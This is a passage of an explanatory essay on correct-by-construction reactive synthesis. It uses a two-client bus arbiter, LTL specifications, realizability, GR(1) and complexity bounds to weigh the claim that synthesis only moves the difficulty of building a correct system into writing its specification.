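# Does correct-by-construction synthesis remove the difficulty of building a correct system, or move it into the specification?

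## How a controller is synthesised from a specification

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a specification, which is a formal statement of what the controller must do. The controller runs without end, reading inputs at every step and producing outputs in response, as hardware circuits, communication protocols and robot controllers do. The environment is everything that supplies the inputs, including users, other circuits and the physical world.

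Engineers call a synthesised controller correct by construction because the method that produced it guarantees that it satisfies its specification, so nobody has to check the program afterwards. The guarantee covers only the specification, which can miss people's intent, meaning what they want the system to bring about. Critics of synthesis therefore argue that the method only moves the difficulty of building a correct system into the specification. Judging that argument requires knowing what a specification contains and which mistakes in it a tool can find.

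### Two routes to a correct controller

In post-hoc verification, the older approach, an engineer builds the controller first and then checks it against a specification. Model checking is an automated form of this. The engineer gives a tool a finite-state model of the controller and a logical formula, and the tool determines whether every possible run of the model satisfies the formula. If a run violates the formula, the tool returns that run as a counterexample, and the engineer corrects the controller or the formula and tries again.

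In synthesis, the user writes only the formula, and the tool either constructs a controller that satisfies it or reports that none exists. In *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints*, Balachander, Filiot and Raskin (2023) describe synthesis as more ambitious than verification, since the user states what the system has to do and the algorithm works out how. Both methods need a specification, but verification also needs a controller that somebody has already designed.

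### The arbiter and its guarantees

The field's standard small example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource, such as a communication bus, between two clients. Client 1 requests the resource by raising the signal r1, and the arbiter grants access by raising g1. Client 2 has the signals r2 and g2. The environment controls the requests and the arbiter controls the grants.

Specifications for such systems usually come in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about infinite runs. A run is an endless sequence of steps, with each signal on or off at each step. Besides the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then), four operators matter here:

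- G p, "always": p holds now and at every later step.
- F p, "eventually": p holds now or at some later step.
- X p, "next": p holds at the next step.
- p W q, "weak until": p holds at every step before the first one at which q holds, and if q never holds, p holds for ever.

A guarantee is a part of the specification that states what the controller must do. The arbiter has three, where i stands for 1 or 2:

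- Never both grants at once: G¬(g1 ∧ g2).
- Every request eventually gets a grant: G(ri → F gi).
- No grant without a new request: (¬gi W ri) ∧ G(gi → X(¬gi W ri)).

The first half of the last formula forbids a grant before the first request. The second half applies the same rule again after every grant. *Explainable Reactive Synthesis* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) uses the same three properties, but its formula for the last one also forbids a grant in the same step as a client's first request. In that paper's setting, a step's output cannot depend on that step's input. The version here lets the arbiter grant a request in the step it arrives.

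Even this short specification leaves much open. F sets no deadline, for example, so an arbiter that kept every client waiting for a million steps would satisfy the second guarantee.

### Synthesis as a game

A synthesis tool treats the task as a game between the controller and the environment. At each step the environment chooses the inputs, here r1 and r2, and the controller then chooses the outputs, g1 and g2. The controller wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies the specification, and otherwise the environment wins. Treating the bus clients as an opponent covers every sequence of requests they could send, even though nobody supposes they are malicious.

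A strategy is a rule that determines the controller's outputs from the inputs so far, and it is winning if it satisfies the specification for every input sequence. Finkbeiner explains in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* that a winning strategy defines an implementation. If an LTL specification has a winning strategy, it has one that needs only finite memory, so the tool can turn that strategy into a circuit or a program.

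The arbiter has a winning strategy that needs to remember only which client, if any, is still waiting:

| Waiting from before | Requests now | Grant | Waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | none | none | nobody |
| nobody | r1 only | g1 | nobody |
| nobody | r2 only | g2 | nobody |
| nobody | both | g1 | client 2 |
| client 1 | r2 off | g1 | nobody |
| client 1 | r2 on | g1 | client 2 |
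| client 2 | r1 off | g2 | nobody |
| client 2 | r1 on | g2 | client 1 |

No row contains two grants. A client that does not get the resource at once gets it one step later, because waiting clients have priority over new ones. If it asks again while waiting, the same grant answers both requests. Every grant goes to a client that has just asked or is still waiting. All three guarantees therefore hold whatever the clients do, so the specification is realizable, meaning that at least one controller can satisfy it however the environment behaves.

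To find such a table automatically, a tool first translates the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the run and keeps track of open obligations. Two states, "no request open" and "request open", are enough for the guarantee G(r1 → F g1), and a run satisfies the guarantee if it visits "no request open" infinitely often. The tool then represents the game as a graph in which each position records the automaton's state and which player moves next.

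The tool works backwards on that graph. *Program Synthesis* (Mohan, LaFontaine and colleagues, 2023), a set of summer school notes, describes the procedure. The tool starts with the set of good positions, then adds each position where the controller has some move into the set and each position where every move of the environment leads into it. It repeats this step until nothing changes. From any position in the final set, the controller can force a visit to a good one. For a guarantee that needs infinitely many such visits, the tool discards the good positions from which the controller could not force another visit, and computes again. Full LTL uses the same principle but needs more elaborate winning conditions and a computationally demanding translation.

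### When the environment wins

Suppose that the clients cannot wait, and the engineer replaces "eventually" with "at once", so the guarantee becomes G(ri → gi). The environment now wins on its first move by raising both requests, because the guarantee then requires g1 and g2 together, which mutual exclusion forbids. The specification has become unrealizable. This single move is a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to defeat every controller, and tools can return a counter-strategy as proof that no controller exists.

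The changed specification is still satisfiable, which means that at least one run fulfils it, such as the run in which no client ever makes a request. That is not enough for synthesis, because the arbiter cannot stop its clients from making requests. The order of moves also matters. If the arbiter had to choose its grants before receiving the requests of the same step, it could not guarantee an immediate answer even to a single client without issuing grants that had not been requested.

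A counter-strategy can also win without any single decisive step. In *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019) add an external signal *a* to the arbiter and forbid all grants while *a* is off. The environment then raises *r1* once and keeps *a* off forever. The arbiter has not definitely failed at any point, since a grant might still come later, but over the infinite run the grant never comes.

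An engineer can repair an unrealizable specification by weakening its requirements on the controller or by adding an assumption, which is a part of the specification that states how the environment will behave. The arbiter with immediate grants becomes realizable under the assumption G¬(r1 ∧ r2), which states that the clients never request access at the same time. A controller can then satisfy the specification by copying r1 to g1 and r2 to g2 at every step.

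### Assumptions imply guarantees

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues discuss this same arbiter in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014). Its specification has the usual form "assumptions → guarantees", in this case G¬(r1 ∧ r2) → G((r1 → g1) ∧ (r2 → g2) ∧ ¬(g1 ∧ g2)). Like any implication, it is false only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail. If both requests ever arrive together, the assumption is false, so the formula is true whatever the arbiter does from then on.

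Choosing an assumption means deciding what to take as true of the environment, and usually several candidates would make the specification realizable. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give an example from their efforts to specify hardware. A circuit must grant every request at the next step or later, but after a cancel signal or a grant, it must keep the grant off for one step. The environment can prevent the circuit from meeting this specification by sending cancel at every step. Assuming that cancel never comes restores realizability, but the synthesised controller would ignore the cancel signal. Chatterjee and colleagues consider several milder assumptions, some of them too weak, and conclude that it is hard even to define which assumption is the weakest or the most desirable.

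The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957 at a summer institute at Cornell University. *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games* (Thomas, 2008) quotes his wording, which asks for a circuit that meets a given requirement or, failing that, a determination "that there is no such circuit", so the problem included realizability from the start. Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game. Pnueli and Rosner returned to it in 1989 for specifications in LTL. Two earlier attempts to synthesise programs from temporal logic had looked only for a satisfying run, without treating the environment as an adversary. Pnueli and Rosner found a worst-case complexity so high that many practitioners gave up on synthesis.

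GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, was an answer to that cost. It is a restricted form of LTL specification for which synthesis is much cheaper. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, with Pnueli among them, give its core as

(GF p1 ∧ … ∧ GF pm) → (GF q1 ∧ … ∧ GF qn).

GF p means that p holds infinitely often, and each p and q is a combination of signals with no temporal operators. The formula requires the q's to hold infinitely often if the p's do. The specification also includes conditions on the first step and safety rules, which relate one step to the next.

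The arbiter with the external signal a fits the form once the specification contains two extra variables, w1 and w2, that record which clients are waiting. A safety rule turns wi on when client i asks without getting a grant, and off when the grant comes. "Every request eventually gets a grant" then becomes GF ¬wi, because a client that is infinitely often not waiting never waits forever. The last guarantee becomes a safety rule that client i may receive a grant only if it was waiting or asks now. With the assumption that access recurs, the core of the specification is GF a → (GF ¬w1 ∧ GF ¬w2).

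The GR(1) paper's specification for a lift controller is also split into assumptions and guarantees. The assumptions are that no button is pressed at the start and that a pressed button stays pressed until the lift arrives. The guarantees include moving at most one floor per step, serving every call and returning to the first floor when there are no calls. The paper's larger case study is the arbiter for ARM's AMBA, an industrial on-chip bus.

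The implication is also stricter in GR(1) than in plain LTL. The controller may not break one of its safety rules until the environment has broken a safety assumption. Under plain LTL, it could break the rule earlier, provided an assumption failed later.

### Mistakes that a tool detects and mistakes that it does not

Kress-Gazit and Torfah distinguish two errors in writing specifications. An engineer over-specifies a system when she demands more than any controller can deliver, such as immediate grants to clients that may make requests at the same time. She under-specifies it when she leaves out something she wanted. For instance, if she omits the rule against unrequested grants, an arbiter that alternates between the clients regardless of their requests satisfies the specification.

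A synthesis tool detects over-specification when it finds no winning strategy. It then reports that the specification is unrealizable and may return a counter-strategy for the engineer to study. It does not detect under-specification. It returns a controller as usual, and the engineer never sees how it filled the gaps. Kress-Gazit and Torfah call a specification complete if every controller that satisfies it also matches the user's intent. No algorithm can decide this from the formula alone, because the user's intent is not one of the tool's inputs. Checking whether a specification expresses that intent is called validation, and people still have to do it.

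Overly restrictive assumptions, like missing guarantees, can survive the realizability check. Ehlers and Raman (2014) discuss both faults in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*. The arbiter shows how easily an engineer can introduce such an assumption. Its specification became realizable only once we assumed that the two clients never make requests at the same time. If the real clients sometimes do, the engineer has replaced an error that the tool reports with one that it doesn't.

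### Three claims in "merely relocates"

Ehlers and Raman grant that synthesis is appealing but say that it "merely reformulates the challenge" of designing the right system as one of designing the right specification. Such remarks are common in the field, and they can mean that the total difficulty stays the same, shrinks or grows. The answer depends partly on what synthesis is compared with. It adds the task of writing a formal specification for an engineer who would otherwise program the controller by hand without one, but not for an engineer who would verify her program, because verification also requires a specification.

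*Developing a Practical Reactive Synthesis Tool* (2016) reports an experience roughly consistent with the total difficulty staying the same. To find a defect by studying a counter-strategy, the developer had to understand both the specification and the controller she expected, and the paper concludes that synthesising a module takes "similar knowledge and skills" to writing it by hand. This conclusion comes from building one tool and concerns only expertise, so the two methods could still take very different amounts of time.

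Mohan and colleagues give reasons to think that the difficulty shrinks as it moves into the specification. The tool produces the implementation, and it also helps the user with the specification. Each report of unrealizability shows her a corner case that she must either rule out or handle, such as the two simultaneous requests in the arbiter. This does little for an engineer whose specification is realizable but incomplete, because the tool doesn't detect what is missing.

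Ehlers and Raman give the clearest argument that the difficulty grows. When an engineer verifies a finished system, she has to work out whether each failing run is the fault of the system or the specification, and in doing so she corrects both. Synthesis starts without a system, so this cross-check is missing, and Ehlers and Raman hold that a specification is usually harder to design for synthesis than for verification. They argue this without measuring it, and their argument covers only the specification. The total work grows only if the extra effort on the specification exceeds the programming that the tool saves.

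## The view that synthesis removes a difficulty verification cannot

Proponents of synthesis point out that verification also needs a specification. An engineer who verifies a hand-written program therefore describes the same behaviour twice, once in the specification and once in the program, and then has to show that the two agree. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, asks, "Why verify, if we can automatically synthesize a program which is correct by construction?"

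### The work that synthesis saves

Vardi writes in his lecture slides, *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis*, that designing a program is hard and expensive, and so is redesigning it when it fails verification. Verification leaves both tasks to the engineer, while synthesis removes them.

The repair loop can also go on forever. Suppose an engineer verifies arbiters against the unrealizable specification with immediate grants. The model checker returns a run in which both clients make requests at the same time and client 2 waits, so she gives client 2 priority, and in the next counterexample client 1 waits. Each counterexample shows only that her latest program fails, not that every program would. A synthesis tool immediately reports that no program can satisfy the specification. Finkbeiner notes that the need to detect such specifications before verification was a practical reason people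 began studying synthesis.

Work on the AMBA bus arbiter gives some support to the claim that a specification is necessary even without synthesis. Bloem and colleagues found the arbiter hard to specify because ARM's standard leaves many aspects of it undefined. They point out that anyone who writes the arbiter in Verilog, a hardware description language, meets the same ambiguities. They also had to introduce extra signals, but these would help an engineer verify a hand-written arbiter too. Their own hand-written version contained the signals in some form. The argument is weaker for an engineer who would verify only a few critical properties, because synthesis needs a specification that excludes every unwanted controller.

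Synthesis would also move programming from an imperative to a declarative level. Bloem and colleagues claim "some evidence" that this level is preferable, particularly where concurrency matters. The two-client arbiter suggests why, since a single line of its specification requires mutual exclusion for every order in which requests can arrive. An engineer would have to read all eight rows of the controller's table to see that mutual exclusion holds. A third client adds a few similar lines to the specification but changes the whole table.

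Finkbeiner and Klein (2016), in *Bounded Cycle Synthesis*, doubt that this advantage is general. They write that many people find the precise meaning of a program much easier to understand than the precise meaning of a temporal formula. They therefore question whether a program synthesised from a poorly understood specification deserves more trust than a well-understood program written by hand.

### Why a synthesis tool need not decide whether arbitrary programs are correct

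A stronger claim for synthesis is that it avoids a limit that no improvement in verification tools can remove. The halting problem is to determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops, and no algorithm can solve it. The same limit applies to checking arbiters. For any program M, one can build an arbiter that simulates one more step of M at each step of its own run, keeps both grants off while M is running, and raises both if M stops. This arbiter satisfies mutual exclusion if and only if M never stops, so an algorithm that could check mutual exclusion for every arbiter program would solve the halting problem.

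Rice's theorem (1953) generalises the result. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text looks, then no algorithm can decide it for all programs. Engineers can still prove individual programs correct, but no tool can always give them an answer.

A synthesis tool never has to answer this question, because it chooses the program. If the specification requires only mutual exclusion, the tool can return an arbiter that never grants a request, which is obviously correct, and ignore arbiters that simulate other programs. It can also consider only finite-state controllers, because every realizable LTL specification can be satisfied by one.

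Model checking, however, avoids Rice's theorem by the same restriction to finite-state models. Unlike a synthesizer, a verifier has to handle programs people have already written, and many of those do not fit the restriction.

Whether synthesis avoids undecidability also depends on the specification language. Vardi describes an approach from 1969 in which a tool proves that for every input x meeting a precondition there is an output y meeting a postcondition, and then extracts a program from the proof. Suppose the postcondition is "program M has not stopped within x steps", which does not depend on y. If M never stops, every program that returns an output satisfies the specification, and if M stops, none does. Deciding whether a suitable program exists would again solve the halting problem. LTL over a fixed set of on-off signals cannot express such a condition about an arbitrary program.

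### The price in computation

Even where both problems are decidable, synthesis costs more than verification.

| Task | What the tool receives | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying arbitrary programs | a program and a property | undecidable |
| LTL model checking | a finite-state model and a formula | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL synthesis, one controller | a formula | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) synthesis, one controller | a GR(1) specification | O(mnN²) symbolic steps |
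| LTL synthesis, several processes | a formula and the connections between the processes | undecidable in general |

PSPACE contains the problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input. 2EXPTIME contains those solvable in time 2^(2^p), where p is a polynomial in that length. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. LTL model checking is complete for PSPACE, and LTL synthesis is complete for 2EXPTIME. Every PSPACE problem can be solved in single-exponential time, but some 2EXPTIME problems cannot, so LTL synthesis is provably harder than LTL model checking. 2^(2^k) is about 4.3 billion for k = 5 and has 309 digits for k = 10.

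The two exponentials have separate causes. A tool first translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which can make guesses and accepts a run if some sequence of guesses succeeds. For the property "from some point on, p always holds", the automaton guesses when that point has come. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. A model checker can use it as it is, because it only searches for one bad run and can choose the guesses along with the run. A controller has to act before it receives later inputs, so a synthesis tool must first make the automaton deterministic, which adds the second exponential. Vardi cites a 9-state automaton whose deterministic version had 1,059,057 states.

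GR(1) avoids both steps. Its synthesis takes O(mnN²) symbolic steps, where m is the number of conditions that the specification assumes will recur, n is the number that the controller must make recur, and N is the number of possible combinations of signal values. Each symbolic step performs one step of the backward computation on the game graph for a whole set of positions at once. The GR(1) arbiter with the external signal a has seven on-off signals, counting w1 and w2, so N is 2⁷ = 128. With m = 1 and n = 2, mnN² is 32,768. A third client adds three signals and raises n to 3, so mnN² becomes about 3.1 million. The bound is therefore quadratic in N but still exponential in the number of signals.

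GR(1) synthesis needs less computation partly because the user does some of the work. Bloem and colleagues explain that their method avoids the exponential translations because the user supplies the specification as deterministic automata. In the arbiter, the user does this by adding w1 and w2 to track waiting clients. Bloem and colleagues argue that this is not an undue burden, since most requirements in their case studies split naturally into simple properties. Even so, the method moves some of the tool's work into the specification.

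The undecidable case matters because most modern reactive systems consist of several processes, each of which receives only some of the inputs. Pnueli and Rosner (1990) proved in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize* that, for a fixed arrangement of processes, no algorithm can decide in general whether finite-state programs exist, one for each process, that jointly satisfy a specification against all inputs. According to Finkbeiner, two independent processes are enough to make the problem undecidable. It is undecidable when two processes each receive information from the environment that the other cannot fully deduce. Without such a pair, as in a pipeline, the problem is decidable, but the general algorithm takes nonelementary time, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it.

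This limits the argument from concurrency. The bus arbiter handles concurrent clients, but it is a single controller that receives all their requests. When the controller itself consists of several processes with separate inputs, verification has the advantage, because once an engineer has written a finite-state program for each process, a model checker can combine them and decide whether the whole satisfies the formula. Namjoshi, Thakkar and Trefler note in *Modular Synthesis of Reactive Programs* that a tool can still search for a solution by enumerating programs and model checking them. The search ends if a solution exists and otherwise runs forever.

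### Short specifications with enormous controllers

Vardi rejects the objection that 2EXPTIME complexity makes synthesis impractical. He replies that the bound describes only the worst case, and that solvers handle huge instances of other problems with discouraging bounds, such as Boolean satisfiability. He also argues that some short specifications have only enormous implementations, so an engineer designing the controller by hand could do no better in the worst case. On this view, synthesis can take so long because the tool may have to build a very large system from a short formula.

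A short specification can require a very large controller. Suppose the environment sends a sequence of k-bit words and at some point marks one as a question, and the controller must answer whether that word has appeared before. An LTL formula whose length grows roughly with k² can state this requirement. The controller has to remember which of the 2^k possible words have arrived. If two different sets of words left it in the same state, it would give the same answer about a word that belonged to only one of them, and one of those answers would be wrong. It therefore needs a separate state for each set, or 2^(2^k) states in total.

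Vardi derives the size of the smallest controller from the 2EXPTIME lower bound, but this also requires assuming that 2EXPTIME differs from NEXPTIME, the class of problems a nondeterministic algorithm can solve in exponential time. If every realizable formula had a controller of single-exponential size, such an algorithm could guess the controller and model check it in exponential time, and the two classes would be equal. Complexity theorists doubt that they are equal but have not disproved it.

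Explicit formulas settle the matter without the assumption. For every n > 1, Finkbeiner and Klein construct a realizable formula of length proportional to n whose implementations all need at least doubly exponentially many states. The formula describes a monitor for 4n input signals, which must store combinations of requests much as the controller above stores words. They also prove that every implementation has at least triply exponentially many cycles (loops in its graph of states).

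The theorem counts states, which are a poor measure of how much somebody has to design, as Fearnley, Peled and Schewe (2012) point out in *Synthesis of Succinct Systems*. An n-bit counter has 2^n states, but its program is tiny. Similarly, the controller for 10-bit words has 2^1024 states, but a programmer needs only a 1,024-bit table and a few lines of code that mark each word on arrival and look up the one in question. Every implementation needs that memory, which grows to about 137 gigabytes for 40-bit words, but the program becomes hardly any harder to write.

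Fearnley and colleagues asked whether small implementations always exist when size is measured by the program or circuit instead of the number of states. For CTL, a related temporal logic, they proved that every realizable formula has an implementation of polynomial size and memory if and only if PSPACE equals EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in single-exponential time. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, and if they do, some CTL formulas have no small implementation. But identifying a family of such formulas would prove that the classes differ, which is a notoriously hard open problem. Fearnley and colleagues take this as a sign that the formulas people write in practice may well have small implementations. Even a small implementation can be slow, however, because under the theorem it may take exponential time to produce each output.

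A synthesized implementation can be large because of the algorithm and not the specification. Finkbeiner observes that realizable specifications in practice often have reasonably small implementations, whatever the theoretical bound. One component of the AMBA bus controller, TBURST4, needs only 7 states and 7 cycles, but a standard synthesis tool returned a version with 14 states and 61 cycles. The synthesized AMBA arbiter for ten clients was about a hundred times larger than the manual one. The lecture notes *Reactive Synthesis* describe the classic algorithm as optimal in the length of the specification but liable to produce larger implementations than necessary.

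The compactness of LTL also does not fully explain why synthesis from it takes so much time. Synthesis from PPLTL+, a logic that describes infinite runs through conditions on their finite beginnings, is faster, taking single-exponential time. Yet according to *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024), some PPLTL+ formulas are exponentially shorter than their LTL equivalents.

The succinctness argument therefore answers the charge that doubly exponential time is wasteful in principle, but it shows little about typical specifications. Pnueli gives a better reason to think that the tool does substantial work. The relation x = y² specifies a program that computes square roots. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but finding it requires a method. As he puts it, "Checking is easier than computing." This holds even when the result is small. Synthesis spares the engineer the search, although the search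 adds no information about what she wants.

### Which limits remain

For a single controller and an LTL specification, synthesis avoids the problem of judging arbitrary programs. But the engineer must accept a restricted specification language and much higher worst-case complexity, and for several processes she may have no guarantee of getting an answer. Whether synthesis is worthwhile under these conditions depends on the system. Pnueli recommended automatic synthesis for small blocks whose time and space efficiency are not critical, and for checking that a specification is realizable while analyzing it. An engineer can use this check and still write and verify the program herself.

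Neither method shows whether the specification is right. Bloem and colleagues note that validating a specification is not trivial, because it cannot be executed. In their experience, mistakes were immediately apparent because the specification became unrealizable or the resulting system behaved nonsensically, although finding the cause was hard. But they had studied the arbiter closely and tried out the result with hand-written clients. Such a test could miss an omission that matters only under rare inputs.

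## The view that the difficulty only moves, and may grow

Sceptics and supporters describe synthesis in nearly the same words. Kress-Gazit and Torfah write that it shifts the developer's task from writing a program to writing a specification, and they count this as an advantage. Ehlers and Raman put "merely" in front of the same shift. Their objection has its roots in the 1980s, when computer scientists made similar points against program verification and automatic programming. The argument has four premises:

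1. A controller that satisfies its specification does what people want only if the specification expresses what they want.
2. No proof can establish that the specification expresses it.
3. Deciding what a system should do is the hard part of building it, and turning the decision into a program is the easy part.
4. A specification detailed enough to yield the right program already contains every decision in that program.

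If all four are true, an engineer who uses synthesis does the same hard work as before in a different language. Ehlers and Raman make the stronger claim that specifying becomes harder, which needs separate support.

### A proof compares two descriptions

The first premise follows from the definition of correct by construction, but its consequences are easy to underrate. Smith (1985) illustrates them in *The Limits of Correctness* with a program for factoring a positive whole number C. The specification is "given C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C". An engineer proves that her program satisfies it, runs the program on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof is sound because the program always returns 1 and C, which the specification allows. She then adds to the specification that neither number may be 1, but the next version could still return −1 and −14.

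If she then also excludes negative numbers, no program can satisfy the specification for C = 7, because 7 is prime and has no other factors. A synthesis tool for such specifications would report this last mistake, but it would accept both earlier versions, since some programs satisfy them.

Smith concludes that a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible, and he proposes calling this "relative consistency". Synthesis produces relative consistency automatically.

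### No proof reaches the world

Smith supports the second premise with the example of a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large group of Soviet missiles. The designers had not predicted that the moon would reflect the station's radar signals when it rose. In Smith's account, designers first form a model of the world and then write the specification and the program in its terms. A proof that the program meets the specification therefore doesn't show that the model fits the world.

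A synthesised warning system could meet its specification and still raise a false alarm. Synthesis treats the environment as an opponent, so the system would have to meet its guarantees for every sequence of radar signals, including those that a moonrise causes. But a guarantee such as "raise the alarm whenever the radar shows this pattern" is met even when the moon causes the pattern. The engineer wants an alarm only if missiles are coming, but the controller's only inputs are signals, so she has to write the guarantee in terms of those. Smith describes something similar in systems with human operators, where designers end up proving that the system raises a line by 3 volts, when they wanted it to launch a missile only if the attack is real.

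He also asks whose intent a correct system should match. The people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes it to mean nuclear weapons. Finally, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four. A synthesised controller could match the technician's intent perfectly but might not match what the people wanted.

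Ladkin, in *Limiting Program Verification*, agrees that requirements are the weak point but thinks Smith generalises too far. He argues that engineers can rigorously check some requirements, such as that a program compute a certain mathematical function, and those of some systems whose specifications contain only safety properties, which forbid certain things from ever happening. He also argues that people must sometimes be able to describe the world directly, because if they knew it only through models, they could never tell whether a model resembled it.

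Ladkin shows how to isolate hardware failures and operator errors, but finds no comparable way to isolate wrong requirements. Instead of proving that a system does P, an engineer can prove that either the hardware has failed or the system does P. For a system with human operators, she can prove that it behaves as required if the operators do their part. Both statements have the form "assumptions → guarantees" that synthesis uses.

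The second premise therefore holds for some specifications more than others. Mutual exclusion in the bus arbiter concerns the grant signals themselves, so an engineer can be nearly certain that her formula expresses what she wants. Such certainty is harder to reach for a robot. Maoz and Ringert (2018), in *On the Software Engineering Challenges of Applying Reactive Synthesis to Robotics*, describe a Lego forklift with a synthesised controller. Its users care about cargo and collisions, but its specification is written in terms of sensor readings and motor commands.

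Even there, the premise applies equally to hand-written programs, because programmers rely on the same kind of model. It is a reason to think that synthesis leaves a difficulty where it was, but not that synthesis adds to it.

### How much of the work is deciding what to build

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) is the classic statement of the third premise. Brooks divides the difficulties of software into essence, which is inherent in software, and accidents, which accompany its production today but are not inherent. High-level programming languages removed accidents, since programmers no longer had to think about registers and branches, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Brooks believed that most of the remaining work was essential. The hard thing, he wrote, is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". He thought even perfect verification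 would leave the hardest task, arriving at a complete and consistent specification.

Brooks asked whether any single invention could improve productivity tenfold. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort, removing it completely multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). A share of one half gives a factor of 2, and a factor of 10 requires a share of at least nine-tenths. Brooks doubted that the share was so large, but he did not measure it. His argument limits what synthesis could save but does not show that the saving is negligible, because a method that halved the cost of software would still fail his test.

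Synthesis removes some of the essential difficulty as well as accidents. Brooks counts algorithms as part of the essence, and he includes design in the hard part of the work. The arbiter's rule of serving waiting clients before new ones is design. The three guarantees don't include it, and a synthesis tool finds that rule or another that works. The boundary between essence and accident therefore differs from the boundary between specification and program, although the third premise requires them to coincide.

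Brooks considered tools that generate a program from a statement of the problem. He granted that they worked for sorting and for some differential equations, where a few parameters describe the problem and explicit rules select one of many known methods. He found it hard to imagine how this would generalise to ordinary software. Reactive synthesis needs no library of known methods, because it computes a strategy by solving a game. But it covers only a restricted class of controllers, and Brooks was writing about software in general.

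He thought that a client, even with an engineer's help, could not specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. This is his most awkward point for synthesis, which starts from a specification. But synthesis can produce versions to try, sometimes very quickly. Maoz and Ringert's tool took one second to synthesise a controller from the forklift specification, which has 9 assumptions and 12 guarantees. The client still has to discover what she wants by trying those versions.

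### Whether a detailed specification is already a program

Brooks takes the fourth premise from the computer scientist David Parnas. He quotes Parnas as calling automatic programming "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had before. Programmers first used the term for assemblers and later for Fortran. As Brooks summarises him, Parnas argues that in most cases the user has to specify the method of solution and not just the problem, which amounts to writing a program.

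The 2026 blog post *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, from Haskell for all, still makes this claim, in reply to people who say that AI coding agents can generate programs purely from specification documents. The newsletter article *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* replies that a specification corresponds to a set of possible implementations, and a program is one of them. The specification and the program differ as long as the set has more than one member. For example, the arbiter's specification allows a controller that favours client 1 when both clients send requests at once, another that favours client 2, and many that keep both waiting longer than necessary.

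A sceptic can answer that people care about such differences, so a detailed specification has to narrow the set until only the wanted behaviour is left. That specification would contain every decision about behaviour, but it need not contain a method. In Smith's milk round example, the specification requires one delivery at each store with the shortest possible total distance, while the program has to list the turns and stops. His factoring problem shows that the method can be missing even when only one answer is right. If A × B must equal C and A must be the smallest factor of C greater than 1, the specification determines A and B for every C above 1 but gives no procedure for finding them.

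The fourth premise therefore holds for decisions about behaviour but not for decisions about method. An engineer has to make the behavioural decisions she cares about in either language, but synthesis can make the rest for her.

Ladkin doubts that the line between what a system should do and how it does it is so clear. A step-by-step recipe can specify the behaviours it generates, and some programming languages let the programmer state conditions and have the machine search for values that satisfy them. Running specifications as programs makes the line even less clear. Fuchs reports in *Executable Specifications* that Hayes and Jones argued in 1989 against making specifications executable, because this can restrict what the language can express. Fuchs replies that specifications can be executable at almost the same level of abstraction, and that running them gives users immediate feedback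 on the future system's behaviour.

On this view a synthesis tool is a compiler for a very high-level language, much as Parnas suggested. It could still be useful, as Fortran was, even though Fortran was also only a higher-level language. How much work it saves depends on how much of the solution method the engineer still has to write. The specifications for the GR(1) arbiter and the forklift both contain pieces of program. The arbiter needed the extra variables w1 and w2, and the forklift specification includes a monitor, a small state machine that records whether the fork is loaded.

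### Losing the cross-check

The four premises would show at most that the difficulty stays the same. The claim that it grows rests first on Ehlers and Raman's observation that synthesis lacks a cross-check. Suppose that client 1 should go first if both clients make requests in the first step, but the engineer types g2 where she means g1. She has also written an arbiter by hand, and it gives client 1 priority. The model checker returns a run in which both clients make requests and client 1 gets the grant. She inspects the run, sees that the arbiter is right and corrects the formula. A synthesis tool given the mistyped formula would produce an arbiter that lets client 2 go first, without reporting an error.

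The cross-check finds an error because the engineer has expressed her intent twice and the two versions conflict. Smith adds that when they conflict, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program, and that people usually have to adjust both. If both versions contain the same misunderstanding, as in his factoring example, the check does not detect it.

The cross-check also misses omissions. If the engineer leaves out the rule against unrequested grants, her hand-written arbiter satisfies the remaining guarantees, so the model checker returns no failing run. But the omission does less harm than in synthesis, because her arbiter follows the missing rule anyway.

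Synthesis allows other checks on the specification. Ehlers and Raman themselves developed automatic reports on suspicious features of a specification, though they concede that these cannot detect when an engineer has misunderstood the system's purpose. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe a way to separate what the specification required from what the tool chose. A coverage analysis changes one output in one state of the synthesised controller. If the change violates the specification, the specification covers that output; otherwise, the tool was free to choose it. A skeleton is a controller whose outputs in each state are marked on, off or open, where open means either value is allowed. If an arbiter's specification requires only mutual exclusion and eventual grants, the skeleton marks the priority between clients as open.

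With the mistyped formula, however, the skeleton would show that first step requiring a grant to client 2. The engineer would have to notice the wrong client herself, whereas a model checker finds the disagreement for her.

She can restore part of the comparison by writing down a few short runs with the grants she expects and testing the synthesized arbiter on them. This takes far less work than writing a second arbiter, but it covers only the cases she thinks of. Ehlers and Raman are therefore right that synthesis removes a source of information, and the loss matters most when the specification is wrong but realizable.

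### One useful property or all of them

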